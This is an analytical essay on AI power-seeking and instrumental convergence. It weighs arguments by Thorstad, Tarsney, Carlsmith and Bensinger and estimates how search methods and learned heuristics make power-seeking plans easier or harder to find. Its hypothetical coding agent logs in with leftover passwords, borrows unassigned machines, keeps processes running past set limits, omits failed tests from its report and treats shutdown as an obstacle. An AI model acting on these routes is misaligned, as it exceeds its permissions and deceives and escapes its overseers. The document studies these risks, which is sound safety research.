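
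Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of supporting predictions of catastrophe. Such a prediction would require showing that many agents would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too. Turner and colleagues proved a result about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

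Thorstad's sharpest objection is to the way the argument counts states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions would favor entering it. If we accept that result, we have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. We could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that reply gives up counting states, which the original argument about shutdown relies on.

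The item values in Montezuma's Revenge suggest a partial answer. When reward depends on what the agent is carrying, a thousand screens with the same inventory count as one outcome, and so would all of Dreamland. But the strength of the tendency then depends on how we describe outcomes. If every screen can have its own value, the arrangements that favor leaving the first room outnumber those that favor staying by an enormous factor, but the guaranteed factor is three if only the four kinds of item have values. Neither number is the probability that a real agent will leave.

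Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an agent with particular goals from facts about rearranged goals. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a possible person who prefers robbery, but Thorstad may never have been likely to become that person. Thorstad thinks that training on reasonably good data could likewise make dangerous values much less likely than a count of possible goals suggests.

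Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that their results describe what to expect from an arbitrary reward function, while designers usually try to specify a good one. But they argued that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli likewise say that their results are not concerning if the AI shares human interests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well training works, which the theorems don't cover.

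Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the claim against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival usually offers more than destruction in this sense, under the idealized assumption that a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Gallow's finding about survival doesn't rely on that assumption, which may explain much of their disagreement.

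Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict how agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice.

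Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. They are less reliable when many agents hold some power and seeking more is risky. But Tarsney assumes that the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility out of all those available. A planner with little compute is least likely to find the plans it would most predictably want, the long ones that lead to near-absolute power. It can more easily find ways to make small gains, such as getting extra machine time, but these usually involve trade-offs, where Tarsney's results are least predictive.

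## Are power-seeking plans longer than the ordinary plans they compete with?

A power-seeking plan can take only two or three steps. A plan counts as power-seeking if it involves borrowing one computer that the task did not include, or keeping a program running after someone has tried to stop it. The argument that limited compute makes power-seeking strategies hard to find assumes that they are long, which fits a plan to take over the world but not necessarily smaller plans like these.

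Thorstad distinguishes small ambitions from large ones, noting that most people want a salary but hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity. The distinction also matters for search, because more ambitious plans are much longer.

### From a few steps to thousands

The table below orders five kinds of strategy roughly by length, with examples for the coding agent. The lengths are guesses.

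| Strategy | What the coding agent might do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a process running | Start the tests in a mode that outlasts its own session | 1 to 3 |
| Using access that happens to be available | Find a password in a configuration file and log in with it | 2 to 5 |
| Obtaining more compute or money | Run the tests on computers outside the task, or rent some on the company's account | 3 to 20 |
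| Influencing overseers | Leave a failed test out of its report, or persuade a team to give up code reviews | 1 to several hundred |
| Taking control on a large scale | Gain lasting command of many systems, and protection from shutdown | 1,000 or more |

Some of these actions are usually innocent. Programmers often use a command to keep long jobs running after they log out. The same command becomes power-seeking when an agent uses it to get around a time limit that somebody set.

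The short power-seeking plans are short because people have already done most of the work. A cloud company has built the data center and written the software that rents out its machines, so an agent with a valid account needs only a few commands to get a thousand processors. Without that company, getting them would take years of construction. The length of a power-seeking plan therefore depends on what the agent can already access, and these plans get shorter as people make more of the economy available through simple commands.

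Plans to influence overseers vary the most in length. Leaving a failed test out of a report takes no more effort than including it, but persuading a company to abolish its code reviews could take months of messages, each depending on the replies to the one before.

An agent that starts with ordinary access has no comparable shortcut to large-scale control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning toward distant goals against opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI could use some of these abilities to gain others. One that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills, for example, but that would itself be a large project. Bostrom also measures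 these abilities relative to those of other agents, so competent opposition makes the work larger.

### Planning in outline first

Counting actions can overstate how hard a long plan is to find, because a planner can choose an outline before it works out the details. Arbital's choice between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later" is an extreme example. A planner choosing between these compares only two candidates, however many actions the first eventually involves. Arbital uses the example to show that an outsider can guess the better option without being able to predict the details. If the choice is that easy for an outsider, it should also be easy for a planner with little compute.

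At this point the planner has found only an intention. Arbital expresses more confidence in "acquire resources" than in a narrower strategy such as mining them with pickaxes, because a narrow strategy is much more likely to have a better alternative. But a planner can't carry out a plan as vague as "acquire resources". It still has to find out which machine to use and how to log in.

Planning on several levels can greatly reduce the computation needed to find these details. Suppose the coding agent's thousand-step plan divides into ten stages, each stage into ten tasks and each task into ten steps, with ten options for each stage, task and step. The planner first searches for a sequence of ten stages, then for the tasks in each stage, and finally for the steps in each task. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 searches of 10^10 sequences each, or about 10^12 sequences in total. A computer that checks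 a billion sequences a second would finish in under twenty minutes, whereas a search through all 10^1000 sequences of actions would never finish.

The calculation assumes that the planner can recognize a good sequence of stages before it knows the steps, and that it can plan each stage independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for a plan to seize many systems. "Gain access to the power company" is easy to write down as a stage, but the planner may discover only at the lowest level that one of the tasks in that stage can't be done in ten steps. If each stage or task has a 90% chance of being feasible, the chance that all 110 are feasible is about one in 100,000. The planner can replace the ones that fail, but a replacement may spoil later stages, forcing the planner to redo much of the search. This is why a language model can easily propose an outline for world conquest, as Drexler observed,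 without doing most of the computation needed to find a workable plan.

A planner also doesn't need to work out a thousand-step plan in advance once it has chosen to gather resources whenever it can. It can find a three-step gain, take it, and then look for the next. If each gain requires searching 1,110 sequences, then 333 gains, or about a thousand steps, require searching about 370,000, which is fewer than the search for the six-step fix requires. This works only if each gain is worth having by itself or makes the next one easier, like a lock that clicks at each correct digit. The planner also needs a reason to keep gathering resources once its tests are fast enough, and the goal of fixing one program doesn't provide one.

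### Working backward from an obstacle

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed the General Problem Solver, a program that used means-ends analysis. It looked for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then picked an action that reduced that kind of difference. If something prevented the action, the program made removing that obstacle a new goal and applied the same method to it.

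Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't run without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone them. A search that started from everything the parent could do that morning would have no basis for trying the telephone before unrelated actions.

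Solving obstacles one at a time can save a lot of search. Suppose each obstacle has ten possible remedies, only one of which works, and the planner can tell at once whether a remedy would remove the obstacle. A chain of five obstacles then takes at most 50 tries, while a blind search through five-step plans could take 100,000.

With this method, the planner also treats limits on itself as problems to solve. Suppose the coding agent has repaired the program, but the full set of tests takes four hours and the deadline is an hour away. The remaining difference is a shortage of time, which a faster machine would reduce. The agent doesn't have permission to use the faster machine, so getting access becomes the next goal. It could ask an administrator or use a password that somebody left in a configuration file.

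Means-ends analysis doesn't favor asking for permission. It treats a permission that somebody deliberately withheld the same way as a file that somebody forgot to install, because both are unmet requirements for an action. A preference for asking has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's training or a rule about which actions it may consider.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to resist shutdown. If the agent's plan lasts until two o'clock and an operator intends to stop the agent at noon, the operator's intention is an obstacle to finishing the plan.

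An agent can recognize this obstacle only if it knows enough about its own situation. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, it has to understand that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals of their own, and that it is part of a complicated world that can affect its goals. The article predicts that once the agent realizes it can't act while the computer is off, it will by default ask how to prevent a shutdown. If it can also predict its programmers' behavior, it may ask how to make them decide against a shutdown, or how to keep them from learning something that would lead them to shut it down.

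According to Arbital, programmers could teach an agent this knowledge, or the agent could learn it by itself if it were general enough, which it might become by improving itself. In 2016, Arbital judged that machine learning was well below the level at which such reasoning would appear. That judgment is out of date, since today's language models can explain what a server is, who can turn it off and why they might want to. Developers also often tell an agent in its instructions which machine it is working on and what it may use. An agent now often starts planning with knowledge it once would have had to discover.

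Means-ends analysis requires the planner to already know which actions reduce which differences between the current state and the goal. Removing one obstacle may also bring back another, just as actions can undo earlier work in Bylander's planning problems. A missing permission is a single obstacle with a few familiar remedies. Large-scale control would involve thousands of obstacles, many of them people who change what they do in response to the agent, so the method saves much less compute in finding that plan.

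### Which plan comes up first?

A planner that uses first-success search takes the first plan it finds that succeeds, so the order in which it examines plans matters. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

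Bostrom argued that a maximizing agent would keep checking the count. But *Superintelligence 12*, another guide from the reading group on his book, says that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than direct work.

On an easy task, first-success search will usually end with the ordinary plan. The coding agent can fix the program in six steps. Borrowing a faster machine would add three steps without repairing anything, making a nine-step plan. If the agent tries shorter sequences first, it will find the six-step fix within 1,111,110 sequences and stop. Finding the nine-step plan would have taken up to 1,111,111,110.

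Gaining power first adds steps to a plan, but it can also make some later steps unnecessary. A planner that tries shorter plans first will find the power-seeking plan before the ordinary one only if gaining power saves more steps than it takes.

This can happen even on an easy task. Suppose most of the six-step fix consists of writing a component that another team has already written and keeps in a private folder. The agent could copy it with a leftover password in two steps and finish the repair in two more. This four-step plan oversteps the agent's access, but it is two steps shorter than the ordinary plan, so the agent finds it first even though the ordinary plan would also have worked.

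When something blocks the ordinary plan, the search has to continue. Suppose the company accepts a fix only if the full tests pass within the hour, but the assigned machine needs four hours to run them, so the six-step fix is no longer good enough. A blind search limited to ten million sequences will stop while it is still trying seven-step sequences, so it will never reach the nine-step plan.

An agent that uses means-ends analysis can identify the slow tests as the obstacle and search for the fix and the faster machine separately. It has to try at most 1,111,110 + 1,110 = 1,112,220 sequences. The budget that is too small for a blind search to find the nine-step plan is therefore about nine times what this agent needs. We can't tell which plans a compute limit rules out unless we know how the planner searches.

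Instead of borrowing the machine, the agent could run only the tests relevant to its repair, rewrite the slowest tests, or ask for more time. If all four options take three steps and the agent tries them in random order, it will try borrowing the machine first in a quarter of cases. If the company forbids partial tests and nobody answers requests for more time, only two options remain and the share rises to a half. Removing these honest alternatives makes the power-seeking plan more likely, unless the agent can also stop and report that it couldn't meet the deadline.

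A stricter standard of success can have the same effect. A plan with a 95 percent chance of making ten paperclips makes 9.5 on average, which satisfies Armstrong's agent when its target is 9. If the target is 9.9, the plan falls short and the agent goes on to consider plans with more machines or more checking. An agent whose developers demand near certainty may therefore search much like a maximizer, even though it would stop if it reached the target.

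A first-success planner may also accept a power-seeking plan that a maximizer would reject. Arbital warns that a strategy isn't convergent just because it would help. You could pay one person $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, but paying someone else $400 is probably smarter. A maximizer with other uses for the money would look for the cheaper ticket. A first-success planner with a budget of $25,000 might buy the expensive one because it found that seller first. Similarly, an agent might break into another machine when a slightly longer search would have found a simple setting that makes the tests run faster.

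Extra compute could make an agent of this kind less likely to seek power, but only if the agent used it to keep looking for better plans. If the agent still stops at the first plan that works, it will leave most of the extra compute unused.

### Plans the search leaves out

An agent may finish its work without ever considering a power-seeking plan. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists "takeover-inclusive search" among the conditions for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, meaning that its search must include a plan for doing so. In a 2025 essay for the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith broadened the condition to cover all "rogue options", which are plans to gain or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The AI has to know enough about the world to recognize the routes to power and the benefits of having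 it, but even with that knowledge it may not consider those routes.

Carlsmith describes two ways an AI can fail to consider a power-seeking plan. In the first, the AI would have rejected the plan anyway. If somebody asks you for coffee, you probably don't consider taking over the world to make sure you can get it. You would dismiss the idea at once if it occurred to you, which may be part of why it doesn't. In the second, the AI would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt and would profit from robbing an elderly neighbor but never thinks of doing so, which is a mistake by the sociopath's own standards.

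Which case applies depends on how the AI's best rogue option compares with its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions (her ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (her inhibition), how bad it would be to fail (her failure aversion), and how satisfied she is with her current job.

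Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI calculates strictly, but in the simplest version it prefers the rogue option if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S,

where p is the chance of success, A is ambition, I is inhibition, F is failure aversion and S is satisfaction with the best alternative.

Suppose the coding agent values an on-time fix at 10, a late one at 6, and getting caught using a machine that nobody assigned to it at −20. It also dislikes using such a machine, so an on-time fix that relies on one is worth only 9. If the agent has a 90 percent chance of not getting caught, borrowing the machine is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, slightly more than a late fix. At 80 percent, borrowing is worth only 3.2. An agent that never thinks of borrowing the machine therefore loses 0.1 if the chance is 90 percent and nothing if it is 80 percent.

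In both cases, an observer sees only that the agent delivers its fix late and leaves the other machine alone. But if the agent gets more compute and thinks of using the machine, it will reject the plan when the chance of success is 80 percent and choose it when the chance is 90 percent.

Carlsmith finds the second case more worrying to rely on, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent AI making "ongoing mistakes". A planner with little compute should make more mistakes than a superintelligence, so relying on its mistakes is less unreasonable. But the mistakes would still have to continue, and an agent that almost never notices a profitable rogue option on a single task is likely to notice one over enough varied tasks. Its developers would also lose the protection whenever they gave it better tools for finding plans, which they have a commercial reason to do.

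Carlsmith mentions a stranger case, which Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to him. An AI might in some sense be trying not to think about a kind of plan that it would choose if it considered it. Failing to consider such a plan would then not really be a mistake. People sometimes stay out of trouble this way, but it is hard to say how a developer would check that an AI was doing it reliably.

Carlsmith expects capable planners to consider rogue options by default. Companies want AI that understands the world and searches creatively for ways to reach a goal, and an AI with those abilities can also find ways to gain power. He allows that an aligned AI might never consider such plans. Developers might also learn to filter the plans an AI considers, which could remove rogue plans whether the AI would have chosen or rejected them.

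Time limits also favor short plans. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into a lot of extra compute, even if the compute would help. That limit rules out the longest strategies in the table, but an agent can log in with a password from a configuration file in seconds. A five-year task, such as helping a company grow, leaves time for much longer strategies.

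Carlsmith also argues, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover makes a very strong assumption, that the AI could take over easily and in many different ways. If it could, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that its inhibitions allowed. Without that assumption, he thinks, it is much less clear that the AI's incentives favor a takeover. Having many routes also makes search easier, since a planner is more likely to find one of a thousand workable plans than the only one. The assumption is more plausible for small gains in power than for world takeover. A large company's network may contain dozens of leftover passwords and idle machines, and an agent that tries one and fails may be little worse off.

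### Are most successful plans dangerous?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger starts from plans instead of planners, which seems to make the argument about how much compute the search takes irrelevant. He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length, knowing only that the plan would achieve something extraordinarily hard, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain as software). Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

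Bensinger gives three reasons. Success at such a hard task usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and eliminate threats. Finally, human bodies and the food, water and air that people need are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. He accepts that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not. On this view, the danger is "in the task itself", whatever kind of agent carries it out.

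If the planner has ten actions to choose from at each step, one natural way of weighting plans by length makes a plan ten times less likely for each step it adds. The coding agent's six-step fix is then a thousand times as likely as the nine-step plan that borrows a machine first. So on an easy task, this weighting favors the ordinary plan, just as a search that tries shorter plans first does.

Bensinger's claim is about tasks so hard that the ordinary plan is very long or doesn't exist. Suppose a laboratory could achieve whole-brain emulation in 400 steps with the computers it has, or in 390 steps, including the seizure, if it first seized a data center. Suppose also that each extra step makes a plan ten times less likely. The plan with the seizure would then be 10^10 times as likely as the plan without it. If the seizure instead made the plan ten steps longer, the plan without it would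 be 10^10 times as likely. Nobody has counted the plans for such a task, so "the vast majority" is a judgment about how much extra resources help.

A short program can produce a very long series of actions, which supports Bensinger's view. "Build a powerful optimizer and let it solve the problem" might be short in a formal language even if it leads to a million actions, many of them dangerous. If we measure the length of a plan's description instead of counting its actions, the weighting penalizes long power-seeking strategies less. But a short description doesn't help a planner with little compute until the planner can work out what the plan would do or carry it out.

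Turner replied to Bensinger that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Bensinger's claim is about most of the plans that would succeed at a hard goal, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. To say what "most" plans are like, we have to give each plan a weight, and in Turner's view any choice of weights already assumes something about how the AI generates and selects plans. For example, an AI that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even when both have the same options.

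Turner agrees that the world determines the available options and their trade-offs. The danger comes from the task if every way of completing it is harmful, and entirely from how the AI selects its plan if safe plans are easy to find. Most cases lie in between. Suppose the best safe plan has a 70 percent chance of success and the best dangerous plan has a 90 percent chance. The world then determines that choosing the safe plan lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. An AI that selects only for success will choose the dangerous plan, while an AI that rules out dangerous plans will accept the lower chance.

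Defenders of Bensinger can answer that counting is often a good guide even when we know another outcome is possible. When you close a door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost never trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, a machine could produce an uneven split by tracking the particles and moving the door to let them through in only one direction, but we can predict what will happen with an ordinary door without ruling out such a machine.

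The comparison works only if whatever selects the AI's plan doesn't screen for danger, just as an ordinary door doesn't sort the particles. Developers try to make training select against dangerous behavior, for example by rewarding models for refusing harmful requests. Bensinger's essay argues separately that this won't be enough. It predicts that machine learning will produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. It also argues that training on human text doesn't solve the problem, because a system can predict humans well without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't resemble a cloud.

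So Bensinger's conclusion does depend on an assumption about how AI will select plans. Turner is right that the danger can't be in the task alone, but that doesn't show that the assumption is false. Turner also allows for the weaker conjecture that optimizing hard for success will by default produce planners that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. Bensinger's argument still gives a reason to expect safe plans to be scarce for extremely hard tasks. For those tasks, a developer would need strong evidence that training had steered the AI toward the safe plans.

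When a planner has little compute, its search order acts as a way of weighting plans, with the most weight on those that come up early. Even if nearly every workable plan for a very hard task involves seizing resources, such a planner will usually fail at the task. On an everyday task with an obstacle, perhaps only a few of the workable plans involve seeking power, but the planner may find those first if training has taught it to start with nearby machines and stored passwords.

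## How far do learned heuristics cut the cost?

A planner that has practiced similar tasks, or read about them, may know which intermediate results are worth aiming for, how often each action turns out to be useful, or how promising a situation is. Such learned heuristics can greatly reduce the amount of search needed, but a heuristic that makes one plan easy to find can make another harder to find.

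### Subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate result that splits a long plan into shorter ones. If subgoals divide a plan of d steps into k stages of equal length, and the planner can search each stage by itself, the number of sequences falls from b^d to about

k × b^(d/k).

A blind search for the coding agent's six-step fix may have to try up to a million sequences. If the agent knows what it should have achieved after three steps, such as a test that reproduces the fault, it can search for each three-step half separately and try at most 2 × 10^3 = 2,000 sequences. A thousand-step plan with a known subgoal every five steps would take at most 200 × 10^5, or 20 million.

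When subgoals are a fixed number of steps apart, a plan twice as long takes only twice as much computation to find. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows analytically that planning on several levels can reduce the search from exponential to linear in plan length, if certain assumptions hold.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to find the subgoals. Suppose the coding agent has a list of candidate halfway points and learns which one is right only when the second half of the plan succeeds. It can spend 2,000 sequences on each wrong candidate, so with more than 500 candidates it may try more sequences than a blind search would. The reduction in search depends on knowing the right subgoal in advance, usually from earlier tasks or from the experience of others.

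In some problems, the obvious subgoals don't stay achieved. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The solved cube is naturally described as a set of subgoals, but every algorithm known at the time had to undo subgoals it had already reached. A plan to seize many systems could have the same difficulty if each gain alerts defenders who then take back earlier ones.

### Learned action probabilities

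A neural network can learn from earlier tasks how likely each action is to be the right next step. Multiplying these probabilities along a plan gives the probability π of the whole plan. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, turned this into a search method with a guaranteed limit on its cost, which they call Levin tree search. The method keeps a list of partial plans and always examines the one whose length divided by its probability is smallest. It finds a plan with d actions and probability π after examining at most

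d / π

partial plans.

To prove this, suppose the search succeeds on a plan whose ratio of length to probability is c. Every partial plan it examined earlier had a ratio of at most c, so its length was at most c times its probability. The branches searched so far are alternatives to each other, so the probabilities at their ends add up to at most 1, and their lengths add up to at most c. Every partial plan examined lies on one of these branches, so the search has examined at most c partial plans.

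Dividing by length matters because a search that always took the most probable partial plan could follow one endless branch and never reach a slightly less probable plan that works.

The table applies the limit to the coding agent's plans. A probability of 0.1 per step means that the agent has learned nothing.

| Steps in the plan | Probability of each step | Partial plans to examine, at most |
|---|---|---|
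| 6 | 0.1 | 6 million |
| 6 | 0.5 | 384 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10^304 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 6 × 10^48 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 23 million |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2,700 |

A network that guesses right half the time at each step makes the six-step fix easy to find but does almost nothing to make the thousand-step plan feasible. Even 90 percent accuracy is far too low for a thousand steps. At 99 percent, a fast program could find the plan, but a language model that spent 100 tokens on each partial plan would still need up to 2.3 billion tokens. Long plans therefore become feasible rather suddenly, as a planner's guesses at each step go from good to nearly perfect.

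These are upper limits, and a blind search for the fix actually takes at most about 1.1 million sequences. But *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) notes that for any learned probabilities, there are sets of problems on which no algorithm does much better than d/π in the worst case. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same method and limit to language models, with written reasoning steps in place of actions.

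Orseau and colleagues tested their method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. They trained a network on computer-generated levels and then gave the search 1,000 new ones. The search solved 88 levels when all moves had equal probabilities and it could examine up to 100,000 partial plans per level. It solved all 1,000 with the network's probabilities, examining about 6,600 partial plans per level on average. The solutions were about 40 moves long.

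Training the network had taken 3.5 billion steps. Orseau and colleagues point out that a blind search of just one level, without merging identical states, would take as many steps by the time it reached a depth of 16 moves.

Training can't make every plan quick to find, because the probabilities of the options at each step add up to 1. Suppose the coding agent has learned only from ordinary repairs. It gives each step of the fix a probability of 0.9, but gives only 0.001 to contacting a machine outside the task, the first step of the plan to get extra machine time. If the other two steps of that plan each have a probability of 0.9, the agent may have to examine 3 / (0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3,700, partial plans to find it. A blind search would find it within 1,110. The same training reduces the number for the fix to 11, so the agent will almost certainly find the fix first.

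If borrowed machines had often sped up the agent's work during training, the first step might also have a probability of 0.9. The agent would then find the plan after examining about four partial plans.

### Learned value estimates

A planner can also learn how good a situation is likely to prove. It then looks only h steps ahead and lets a learned estimate stand in for everything beyond. It scores a sequence as

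r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1)r_h + γ^h v(s_h),

where r₁ to r_h are the rewards it foresees, γ is the discount factor, s_h is the situation at the edge of its view, and v is the estimate of the rewards still to come from there. This takes about b^h sequences, however far away the rewards are. That is why a planner that has learned to value hubs needs to see only as far as the hub itself.

The learner forms its estimates from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous situation toward the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the new situation. Over many attempts, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the situations that tend to lead to it.

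*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which uses such estimates. The program learns to predict the results of its actions and practices inside those predictions. It imagines only 16 steps at a time and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it doesn't look ahead at all.

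An agent with good value estimates can seek resources without any plan for using them, much as people save money before they know what they'll buy. If extra machine time helped with many of the coding agent's training tasks, the agent may have learned a high value for situations where it has more machines. It would then need to find only the three steps that get it another machine. If machines outside the task never helped in training, or the agent lost reward for using them, its value estimates would steer it away from them.

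### Trading training for search

Learned heuristics reduce the compute needed for planning, but training them takes compute too, as board games show most clearly. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and both guide a search. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search favored, so in later games it can suggest moves immediately that it previously needed a search to find.

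*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine at the time, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. These position counts somewhat overstate how much computation AlphaZero saved, because running its large neural network on one position took much more computation than Stockfish's evaluation did. Training also used about 5,000 specialized chips, although AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training.

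*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search can be replaced by extra training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a program that searches 512 positions per move could stop searching and still play as well after about 200 times as much training.

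Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. It doesn't, and Jones suggests this is because a search improves play in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But training happens once and every later move benefits from it, so a company that runs an agent millions of times has a strong reason to put compute into training rather than search.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly regular gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. But the rate of ten to fifteen is specific to Hex and shouldn't be expected to hold for an agent on a company network.

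In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without search. They first had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these scores, and to play, it scores each legal move once and picks the best. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about 1 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain that result.

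The network didn't fully match its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, with Stockfish given the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used for scoring. A player that far behind can expect about 9 percent of the points. Search also helped the other networks in the tournament. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 without search, when it played its most probable move, to 2470 with 400 simulated continuations per move.

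Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. The strongest engines still combine learning with search. Stockfish now has a neural network, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its April 2026 rating as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela.

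### Learning long strategies with and without examples

Board games have short lists of legal moves and exact rules. Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a large open world, is closer to the problem of finding a long plan. Making a diamond pickaxe usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. Even collecting one log means holding down the attack key for 60 actions in a row. A player that pressed the key at each step with 50% probability would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts.

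Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, pretrained their agent on 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the team recorded about 2,000 hours of play by contractors, trained a network to infer the keys from the picture, and used it to label the online videos. A second network then learned from the labeled videos to predict what a human player would do next.

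The team next trained this network by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to reward. The network got a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. A network that started without the video training got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The best version, which also had extra training on videos of the early game, found diamonds in almost 20 percent of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent.

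DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human examples. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of playing time, using one graphics processor for nine days. The video project had used 720 processors for nine days just to learn from the videos. But DreamerV3's task was easier, because it had a simpler set of actions, didn't have to hold down a key to break a block, and had to obtain only the diamond, not the pickaxe. A successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds from recordings, without playing the game during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it can learn most of what it knows from videos that don't include a record of the players' actions.

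Both kinds of agent were rewarded for intermediate items, which served as subgoals. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps but were not directly rewarded for using them. The hiding team gained a point whenever all its members were hidden from the seekers and lost a point otherwise. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports when each new strategy appeared.

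| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |

Training produced these strategies without anyone having to plan them in advance. Once the hiders had shelters, a seeker that happened to use a ramp to get over a wall scored points, and training made that behavior more common. The researchers expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked, but the seekers then learned to exploit a feature of the simulated physics that let an agent move a box while standing on it.

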